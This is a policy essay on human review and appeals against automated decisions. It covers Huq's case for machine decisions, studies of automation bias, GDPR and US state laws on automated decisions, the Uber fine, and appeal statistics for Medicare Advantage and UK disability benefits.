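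Huq gives the most space to reason-giving, the argument that people like Catherine Taylor know things that the system doesn't. He answers that we should look at all the decisions, not just hers. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula, were no longer binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Research has also found that when probation officers override a risk score, predictions become less accurate overall.

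He also objects to a narrower right, available only to people whom the system refused and perhaps only to those close to the threshold. People with bad cases, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal along with the Catherines, who have good ones, and a reviewer has no easy and reliable way to tell them apart. Where the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, a new kind of fact cannot count anyway. If the system lacks a variable it needs, the agency should add it for everyone, and correcting decisions one at a time could delay that change.

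A related argument is that the state should not act against someone on the basis of statistics about other people. Huq borrows an example from the philosophy of evidence. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is probably blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her evidence, unlike his, depended on the screen's actual color.

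Huq thinks this difference matters when the state blames people for something they did. Punishing them on statistics alone won't deter anyone, because the statistics are the same whether or not a particular person broke the rule. The difference matters less for predictions. The example gives a benefits agency good reason not to accuse a woman of fraud just because nine in ten people with similar files committed it. But she needs evidence about herself, such as her payroll record, and software can read that. Huq likewise points out that machines aren't limited to statistical evidence and that humans won't necessarily use any other kind.

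Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details to later work. Someone in Taylor's position could demand that the government test and repair the system, but not that a person look at her file. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment, or where there is too little past data or no way to measure what matters.

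The administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese endorses this position in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that people already choose automation when it works. eBay offers an automated tool for settling disputes, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Since some government appeals take years, he expects that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision. The eBay example is encouraging for small disputes between buyers and sellers, but it is weaker evidence for disputes over government benefits, where the agency opposing the claimant also runs the tool and she can't go elsewhere.

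### How strong is Huq's argument?

Huq's evidence is open to doubt even if one accepts his test, the total effect on errors. His examples mostly concern officials who adjusted a formula's output at their own discretion, and they don't isolate cases in which the affected person supplied a fact that someone then verified. The sentencing example has another weakness, since growing differences between judges would be an improvement if they reflected real differences between defendants. Huq doubts that they did, but he concedes that disparities alone don't prove a flaw.

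The invented benefits agency shows what Huq's argument requires. Of the 600 people who contest a refusal each year, 120 were wrongly refused and 480 correctly. A soft-hearted reviewer who reversed one refusal in ten regardless of the evidence would correct 12 wrong denials and create 48 wrong grants, as Huq fears. But the agency's present procedure corrects about 40 wrong denials, so it would increase errors overall only if it also created more than 40 wrong grants, by reversing more than one in twelve of the correct refusals. If a wrong denial does $3,000 of harm and a wrong grant $2,000, the procedure does more good than harm, not counting its running costs, as long as it creates fewer than 60 wrong grants. Reviewers should stay below that number if they require a payslip or an employer's confirmation, but may not if they rely on their impression of the claimant.

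Huq is right to prefer repairing the system when a fault affects many people. But repairs take time, and someone may lose her home while she waits. Huq also allows that individual appeals might help diagnose faults. This is a larger concession than it appears, because an agency can't fix a payroll feed it believes is accurate.

His point about fixed lists of facts does not cover Taylor's case, because she needed the housing office to stop using somebody else's record rather than to consider a new kind of fact. Her case supports letting people correct their files, but it doesn't show that a human has to make the correction. A program that checked more identifying details before attaching a record to her file might have prevented the mistake.

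The best argument for having a person review the case comes from Huq's exception for moral judgment. Suppose a claimant says that compensation for an injury should not count as earnings. To answer her, someone has to decide what the earnings rule is for and whether applying it here would be fair. Huq wrote in 2020 that machines would not be able to make such decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models can now generate competent discussion of them, so ability is less of a limit than it was. The remaining issue is authority, because an answer to this claimant effectively sets a small piece of policy for everyone with an injury payment. There is a good case for having a public official adopt that policy and be accountable for it, even if a model generated the first draft.

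Mercy also deserves more weight than Huq gives it. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Huq is right that no individual can claim mercy as a right, but a system can still be worse for having no room for it, just as a country would lose something by abolishing pardons even though no prisoner is entitled to one. In a benefits agency, this might mean giving someone the power to write off a debt that a dying man really owes.

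### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A human reviewer can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence points against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. Huq wrote that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine-learning systems. Researchers have since found some, although the results are mixed.

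Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American teenagers had scored in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles with nine facts about the teenager, such as favourite subject and family background. For each block of five profiles, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had made the two sources almost identical and told participants both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

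Being able to adjust the estimates made people more willing to use the model. They chose it 66 percent of the time when they had to accept its answer and about 73 percent of the time when they could change it. Those who could change it also felt more confident in their predictions, but their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for those who could not.

The difference in accuracy is small, but the pattern of corrections is more worrying. Participants changed 64 percent of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest errors, and the changes they made to very wrong estimates were smaller. They also made smaller changes to the model's estimates than to nearly identical estimates from a person, which is a mild form of automation bias.

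But these people had little chance of doing better. They saw the same nine facts as the model, and a very wrong estimate usually meant that those facts were misleading about that teenager, which they could not have known from the screen. They never learned how accurate they were, so they could not improve with practice.

Reviewers did much better in a study of real decisions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a tool that uses government records to score reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The scores help hotline workers decide which families to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault made some inputs appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

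The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, compared with about 30 percent of the others. For the highest-risk cases, the system recommended an investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They still declined in 34 percent of these cases, and in 43 percent of those that the system had put in this category by mistake.

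A "true" score here is only what the tool would have produced without the fault, and it could be wrong about the family, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had noticed real problems. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, and they still sent investigators to 57 percent of the families wrongly placed in the top category.

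### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the reviewers differed in what they knew. The hotline workers had heard the call and could open the records, which still had the correct values for entries the tool had read as zero. The emergency doctors also knew things that their risk score left out, but the Swiss participants had no information that the model lacked. "A human in the loop" is a poor description of a safeguard because it doesn't specify what information the human can see.

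| | Hotline workers in Allegheny County | Participants in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model lacked | The call and the correct records | None |
| Experience | Trained to decide without a score | Mostly students, new to the task |
| Power to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval in the highest-risk cases | Yes, without limits |
| Feedback on accuracy | Not studied | None |
| Statement from the affected person | Not part of the study | None |
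| Result | Caught many wrong scores | Made predictions slightly worse |

Experience may also matter. The hotline workers had learned to read the records before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. If not, an agency's reviewers could get worse over several years even if the rules stayed the same. The agency could guard against this by having staff decide some cases without the machine's output.

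De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links heavier reliance on machines to time pressure and complex tasks. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgments most when they received it before forming their own view. A reviewer should therefore read the objection and the evidence and write down a provisional answer before seeing the machine's recommendation.

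Authority is harder to study because reviewers often have it formally but may not be able to use it in practice. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool in the highest-risk cases, but not to agree with it. They disagreed anyway, but staff with a daily quota might not. Sele and Chugunova, in a summary of their work for an Oxford law blog, likewise say that the balance between human and machine depends on the system's reliability, the human's expertise and whether they can see and understand the inputs.

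More recent research has not settled the matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the literature on AI-assisted decisions by judges and found it so fragmented that it is hard to tell what is known. The radiology study by Shah and colleagues also showed that a reviewer's extra knowledge does not necessarily improve the decision.

These findings are a serious problem for laws and policies that simply require human oversight. This requirement can make people more willing to accept a system without making it safer, and it gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame. A better policy would make the agency justify using the system at all and produce evidence that its reviewers catch errors. The public could then examine that evidence before anyone approved the system.

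### What changes when the affected person speaks

Neither study tested participation. The Swiss participants never heard from the teenagers, and the research in Allegheny County did not look at what families said in their own defence. Both groups had to notice a mistake that nobody had pointed out. A reviewer who hears an appeal has an easier job, because the claimant tells her where to look. If a claimant says "The $500 is my brother's", the reviewer can check that claim with one phone call to an employer instead of watching for errors in general.

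De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize evidence from Maryland, where staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence that judges received. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high, possibly because a defence lawyer will object to a figure that is too high but has no reason to mention one that is too low. Judges may instead be lenient when a recommendation looks harsh, so the evidence is only suggestive that such objections make a difference.

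An appeal could also make reviewers' decisions worse. A claimant may mislead them, and a moving story can make them feel they have learned something when they haven't. The override studies therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion, that a reviewer with no new information should not be free to adjust a statistical prediction at will. They don't show that a reviewer with a specific, checkable objection would do badly, and the hotline workers' success with correct records suggests that such a reviewer might do well.

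Human review can also introduce unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. They found no comparable difference in Allegheny County. An agency that lets people override its software should record every override, so that it can check for such patterns.

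### AI drafts that a person signs

Some institutions now combine human and machine review by having AI draft a decision for a human to approve. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, the leading American provider of private arbitration, made an "AI arbitrator" available for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), the system reviews the submissions, extracts the issues, summarizes the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. The lawyer Dominic Sinnott explains that both parties have to opt in.

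The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by at least 35 percent and time by 20 to 25 percent. It published these figures in October 2025, before the tool was available, so they can't be based on its performance in real disputes. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, although the firm expected it to expand to other kinds of cases later that year.

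The arbitrator's main weakness as a model for public agencies is that the human sees a finished draft before reaching a view, an order that Agudo and colleagues found riskier. A more attractive feature is that the association treats the parties as the first level of human oversight. They know the dispute better than the arbitrator does and have a strong incentive to spot a misreading. But unlike the construction companies, benefits claimants usually have no lawyer and have not agreed to the process.

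Nevada's unemployment agency adopted a similar plan in 2024. A Google model would draft decisions in benefit appeals from the hearing transcripts, and a human referee would review them. The claimant has already spoken at the hearing, so the main risk is that the draft leaves out or distorts what she said. The referee can catch this only by checking the draft against the record.

The time a referee saves by using a machine's draft is a useful clue to whether the referee still reviews the case. Suppose a referee needs one hour to study the record and two hours to write a decision. A good draft could save most of the two hours without making the review worse. If the average case now takes 15 minutes, the referee is no longer studying the record, and the decision is effectively automated.

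### Which cases need a person

The choice of reviewer depends largely on the purpose of the review. An agency that wants only correct decisions should test the options on real cases and use whichever makes the fewest harmful errors within its budget. One that accepts the dignity or relational account will want an official to answer even the 50-year-old who applied for a pension. The following division is reasonable for an agency that cares about both.

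Software can decide a case when the dispute is about a fact that the rule already uses and a reliable record settles it. If the employer confirms that the second job belongs to the claimant's brother, the agency can correct the entry and rerun the decision. Staff should check a sample of these cases, but having a person review every one adds little.

A person should decide when:

- the claimant gives a reason for reading the rule differently or making an exception;
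- the evidence conflicts and no record can resolve it, unless tests show that software does better with such cases;
- the decision would accuse her of wrongdoing, or take away something she could not easily get back, such as her home;
- she can't use the automated review or asks for a person.

If the only complaint is that a statistical prediction feels wrong, and nobody has information beyond what the model used, the agency should test the model rather than invite an official to adjust the score.

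This division also gives reviewers more time for each case. Reviewing all 600 of the agency's contested refusals at half an hour each would take 300 hours. If software settles 150 of them from employers' records, reviewers can spend 40 minutes on each of the other 450 in the same 300 hours.

A reviewer who takes on those cases needs:

1. the claimant's own statement and evidence, the data that the system used, and access to the original records;
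2. the power to change the result without more paperwork than it takes to uphold it, and a way to send a faulty rule to someone who can amend it;
3. enough time to read the file, and no target for the share of refusals upheld;
4. a chance to form a provisional view before seeing the machine's recommendation;
5. practice in deciding cases without the machine;
6. a duty to give reasons that respond to what the claimant said;
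7. regular news of which earlier decisions turned out to be wrong, including refusals that she upheld.

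## What the law requires

An agency can give its reviewers the claimant's statement, the original records and the power to reverse a refusal, but the law may not require it to. A law on automated decisions can guarantee the person affected up to four things: that she is told of the decision and its grounds, that somebody hears her side, that a human reviews the case, and that the result changes if she is right. Most laws guarantee some of these and leave the rest to the organization making the decision.

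### Three safeguards in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing a social benefit or an online credit application, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

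An organization can honour one of these rights without the others. For example, a borrower may have missed a payment because she was in hospital. If the lender has an official check only the arithmetic of her score, a human has intervened but nobody has heard her explanation. If it archives her written explanation unread, she has expressed her point of view but nobody has considered it. If it responds to her objection by running the same software on the same file, she has contested the decision with no chance of changing it. Article 22 does not state that the official must read what she wrote, or when an objection must succeed. The sensible reading is that the rights work together, and designers should adopt it without waiting for a court to confirm it.

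The three rights do not automatically apply to a benefits agency's decisions. When a statute authorizes an automated decision, the GDPR requires the statute to include suitable safeguards but lets the legislature choose them. A claimant may therefore have to look in national law for her right to be heard.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the three rights disappear if an official really weighs the case before deciding. European regulators tried to prevent evasion with 2017 guidelines that require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Oddly, Article 22 still lets the borrower insist on stating her view if software refuses her, but not if a conscientious loan officer refuses her after studying the score and the file, even though the officer had no more information about the hospital than the software did. The AI Act's right to an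 explanation covers some of these mixed decisions, but it doesn't entitle her to state her view.

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that the score itself can be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, when a borrower complained, the agency could say that it had refused nobody, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated. Borrowers can now take their objections to the agency. They may still have to go back to the lender afterwards, because a corrected score does not by itself get them a loan.

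Recruitment will probably test this boundary too, because recruiters often see the software's ranking before formally making the choice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, plans a joint enforcement action on automated recruitment in 2027.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would turn the article's restriction on automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are lawful. PPC Land (2026) reports that under the proposal, a company could let software alone make a decision even if a human could have made it. The proposal was not yet law in August 2026, so designers should check its status. If it passes, more people will depend on the chance to reply after a decision.

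Nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch privacy regulator did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the same Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, one of the largest penalties under the GDPR so far. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case and summarizes the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions, which the company has since stopped making.

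Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, but this describes its present process and doesn't establish what a driver could say in 2018.

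Letting the driver dispute the suspension afterwards would not have met the regulator's main objection, because the driver's income had already stopped. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first.

A human can review a case without hearing from the person it affects. One of Uber's reasons for suspending a driver was an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. Suppose a driver left the direct route because the police had closed a road. A reviewer who sees only the map and the fare will probably agree with the software, but the driver could explain the closure. Uber might have stayed outside Article 22 by employing reviewers who never contacted drivers, provided they really weighed the evidence they had.

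Uber has appealed and is still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines was under challenge or already annulled. The Uber decision is therefore better evidence of how regulators read Article 22 than of how courts will rule on it.

A separate EU directive on platform work should give such drivers more protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) describes the directive's main duties. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and the platform must give reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform normally has two weeks to send a precise and well-supported written reply. This duty to reply comes closer to a hearing than Article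 22 does, since it is hard to write such a reply without reading what the worker said.

### The UK: easier to automate, with safeguards afterwards

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organization may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, without first showing that a contract, a statute or the person's consent allows it. The organization must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

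The Act may be better for a benefits claimant than the EU rule, even though it makes automation easier. Its safeguards apply to significant automated decisions in general, so she does not depend on what a particular benefits statute provides. But as in the EU, she loses them if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act also doesn't state that the human who intervenes must consider her representations.

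### California: a human who need not ask

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a human corroborate it. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

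Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner sits idle for 40 minutes a day because her supervisor has asked her to train new staff. The software rates her as unproductive and recommends dismissal. The Act lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, so checking the scanner log might be enough, and the log would show that the scanner was idle. The reviewer may also use managers' evaluations, peer reviews or witness interviews, but the Act doesn't require any of these, or require anyone to ask the worker.

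The notice she receives with her dismissal must state that the employer relied primarily on software, that a human confirmed the output, and whom she can contact for more information. If she asks, the employer has to describe the data about her that the system used. She may then see the 40 minutes and know what to answer, but the Act gives her no right to have the employer consider her answer. She can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary relief. In a case about human review, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

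The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue from the bill and gave them a description of their last 12 months of data instead of a copy. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped account deactivations from the main provisions, so drivers like Uber's probably fall outside the law. (The word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight.) An earlier bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

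SB 947 leaves in place California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions. The regulations take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that the two have very different thresholds.

### Colorado: a careful definition of review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It gives a person rights if a system's output affected an adverse decision and was more than a trivial factor in it, even if a human made the final choice. It therefore applies to many more decisions that combine human judgment and automated output than Article 22 does.

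The organization must give notice that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review", which the Act defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the output. Allegheny County's hotline workers had most of these advantages, while the Swiss students who adjusted a model's estimates had few of them.

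The definition does not mention the person's own statement, although a payslip she sends in would presumably count as available evidence. The organization owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that suits a bank better than a benefits agency. Nor does correcting the data oblige the organization to decide again. The claimant with her brother's $500 on her file could get the entry deleted and remain refused unless she also obtained a review. (An American public agency would separately owe her whatever hearing the Constitution requires.)

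The Act does not cover tools that only summarize information for a human reviewer, so an agency could apparently use a language model to condense claimants' letters without triggering any of these duties, even if the summary left out the decisive sentence. The Act also excludes certain fraud-prevention technologies, which might exempt a system like the one Michigan used.

The attorney general had to set the details of the notices by rule. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required specific reasons. A company could not have cited only its internal policies, and a landlord who demanded a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have had to disclose the score. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft, argued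 that people need more detail. An applicant who is told only that an employer considered her "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check whether four is correct.

The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains that the rules presume a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. An employer that wants to argue that the recruiter made the decision herself will therefore have to keep records of how she made it.

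Enforcement may be light at first. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give an organization 60 days to fix a fixable violation before taking action. His office has indicated that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, considered too vague for businesses to plan around. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) pointed out in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the start of enforcement.

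### A human without a hearing, and a hearing without a human

| Law | Is she told? | Is she heard? | Does a human review the case? | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (contract or consent) | Yes, including the reasons if she asks | Yes, she can state her view | Yes, if she asks | She can contest it, but the article sets no test for success |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Yes, she can make representations | Yes, if she asks | She can contest it, again with no test for success |
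| California, SB 947 | Yes, when the employer announces the decision | No | Yes, beforehand, if the employer relies primarily on software | Only if the reviewer cannot corroborate the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes, before and after | Partly, since she can correct facts | Yes, if she asks and it is commercially reasonable | The reviewer can change it, but a correction alone need not |

SB 947 is the clearest example of a law that requires human review but leaves out the person affected. Its reviewer, like the Swiss participants, may have no information beyond what the software has. A reviewer who also consults the supervisor might learn about the training sessions, but the employer decides whether that consultation happens.

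Under Colorado's right to correct data, a person must be able to get errors in her file corrected, but no human has to read her request. Software could check the correction against an employer's records, which is a sensible way to deal with the brother's $500. The right doesn't help the borrower who was in hospital, because her data was correct and the right doesn't cover scores or predictions.

The EU and UK rules require both human involvement and a chance for the person to be heard, but they don't expressly connect the two. One more sentence requiring the reviewer to consider and answer what the person submitted would connect them. Kenya's data regulator took a partial step in 2026, according to PPC Land, by requiring that a challenge go to a human with the authority to reverse the outcome.

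Organizations can include the affected person in the review without waiting for legislators to require it. Witness interviews already count as corroboration under SB 947, and the warehouse worker is an obvious witness to why her scanner was idle. Her employer could send her the flagged data and ask for an explanation before the reviewer decides.

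## Measuring whether participation improved decisions and was worth its cost

Suppose the benefits agency does more than the law requires. It explains its refusals, asks good questions and lets reviewers reverse decisions. A year later, an auditor wants to know whether any of this improved its decisions. The most readily available figure is the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers change. A high rate doesn't prove that the software is bad, as critics tend to assume, or that the appeals work, as the agency may conclude.

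### One reversal rate, several possible results

In earlier examples, 600 people a year contested a refusal, most of them without a good case. Suppose clearer letters now persuade many people with nothing to add not to contest their refusals. The agency hears from 72 people it wrongly refused, all of whom have a decisive fact or reason, and from 160 of the 1,600 it correctly refused. About 40 of the 72 win, as before. The reviewers also reverse 15 percent of the 160 correct refusals, which creates 24 wrong grants.

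| | Contest | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| Correctly refused | 160 | 24 | 136 |
| Total | 232 | 64 | 168 |

The reversal rate is 64 out of 232, or 28 percent. Of the 64 reversals, 40 were correct and 24 were mistakes, so the net gain is 16 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly reversed 25 percent of sound denials instead of 15 percent, they would make 40 wrong grants and the net gain would fall to zero, even though the reversal rate would rise to 34 percent.

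Other reviewers could produce the same 28 percent with different results. If they reversed 64 of the 72 wrong denials and upheld every correct one, the agency would gain 64 correct decisions. If they reversed only 24 wrong denials and 40 correct ones, it would end up with 16 more errors than it started with.

The reversal rate also depends on who contests. When 600 people contested, reviewers with the same habits would have corrected the same 40 wrong denials and reversed 72 sound ones, a rate of 19 percent. The software issued the same 2,000 denials in both years, so the rise from 19 to 28 percent came entirely from the letters.

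An appeal may succeed because of a document the software never had. If a claimant first sends her payslip with her appeal, the refusal was wrong, but it may have been the only reasonable decision based on her file at the time. Rewriting the software would not help the next person in her position, though asking for payslips earlier might.

### Appeals in health insurance, disability benefits and copyright

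Real appeal statistics are just as ambiguous. The table covers three settings: Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare, the American health programme mainly for those over 65; Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit; and Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. The figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the official British bulletins *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) and *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

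| Setting | How many people contest | Reversed, of those contested | Reversed, of all first decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (2024) | 11.5% of denials | 80.7% | 9.3% of denials |
| PIP (latest figures) | 34% of completed reconsiderations go to appeal | 67% of those decided at a hearing | 3% of initial decisions |
| YouTube Content ID (2025) | 0.51% of claims | 67.4% | 0.35% of claims |

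For Medicare Advantage and YouTube, the last column is the product of the previous two. The 3 percent for PIP is an official figure whose denominator includes successful claims.

#### Medicare Advantage

Doctors usually need an insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before providing expensive care. In 2024, insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests. About 3.3 million of these refusals were wrong if the uncontested ones were wrong as often as the contested ones, but only about 380,000 were wrong if insurers overturned every wrong refusal. The appeal statistics are consistent with either figure.

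The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services narrowed this range by sampling denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) drew its sample from the 12,273 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors re-examined the sample and estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The two figures come from different years and tests, but a gap this wide suggests that people mostly appeal when they have a good case.

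The 13 percent estimate also has weaknesses. The experts saw only the papers insurers supplied, so they could not catch mistakes that only the patient could have explained. A doctor who accepted the denial could usually settle the case alone, but if the doctor thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree. Both probably lowered the estimate. But some of these denials may have been permissible, because official guidance did not make clear how far insurers could add their own criteria.

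Many of the errors could be corrected without new evidence. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the insurer's criteria allowed only one such device in that time. Medicare had no such limit. Another insurer refused a drug because it said records were missing, but they were already in the file. A careful second reader could have corrected both errors without asking the patients anything.

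KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that insurers don't have to report why they reversed a denial on appeal, so a reversal could mean that the doctor sent a missing document or that the first decision was wrong. The published figures also don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff. KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects the growing use of technology such as AI, but clinical staff also review requests.

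In the same analysis's figures for 2025, 67 percent of appealed denials were overturned among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. This isn't directly comparable with the higher 2024 rate, because it covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. A more useful comparison is with the 2025 rates for other kinds of insurance, which were 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers check their denials more closely on appeal. If so, part of the difference in rates comes from the insurers' incentive to review appeals carefully, not from the quality of their first decisions.

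Rates also vary between insurers, from 14 to 86 percent for inpatient rehabilitation after a hospital stay, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. The highest rate in recent reports is for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of denials of this care in June 2024, and that insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials appealed. Either the first reviewers were nearly always wrong about the people who appealed, or insurers gave in to almost anyone who did. Both are good reasons to examine the 82 percent of denials that nobody appealed.

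#### Disability benefits in Britain

PIP is a useful comparison because its reversal rates are high even though officials, not software, make the first decision. They decide after an assessment of how a disability affects the claimant's daily life. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the department to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

Only some disputed decisions reach a hearing. About a third of completed reconsiderations go on to appeal. In 19 percent of appeals, the department changes its decision before the hearing, which presumably removes some of its clearest mistakes from the tribunal's figures. If the department conceded more of its bad cases early, the tribunal's reversal rate would fall even if the first decisions were no better.

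A hearing also changes two things at once, because a new panel reads the file and the claimant can answer its questions in person. Suppose a man wrote on his form that he can cook. The panel might reverse the decision against him because he explains that he can cook only sitting down and on good days, or because it reads his doctor's letter differently. Only the first reversal would be an effect of participation, but the tribunal's bulletin counts both the same way.

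#### Copyright claims on YouTube

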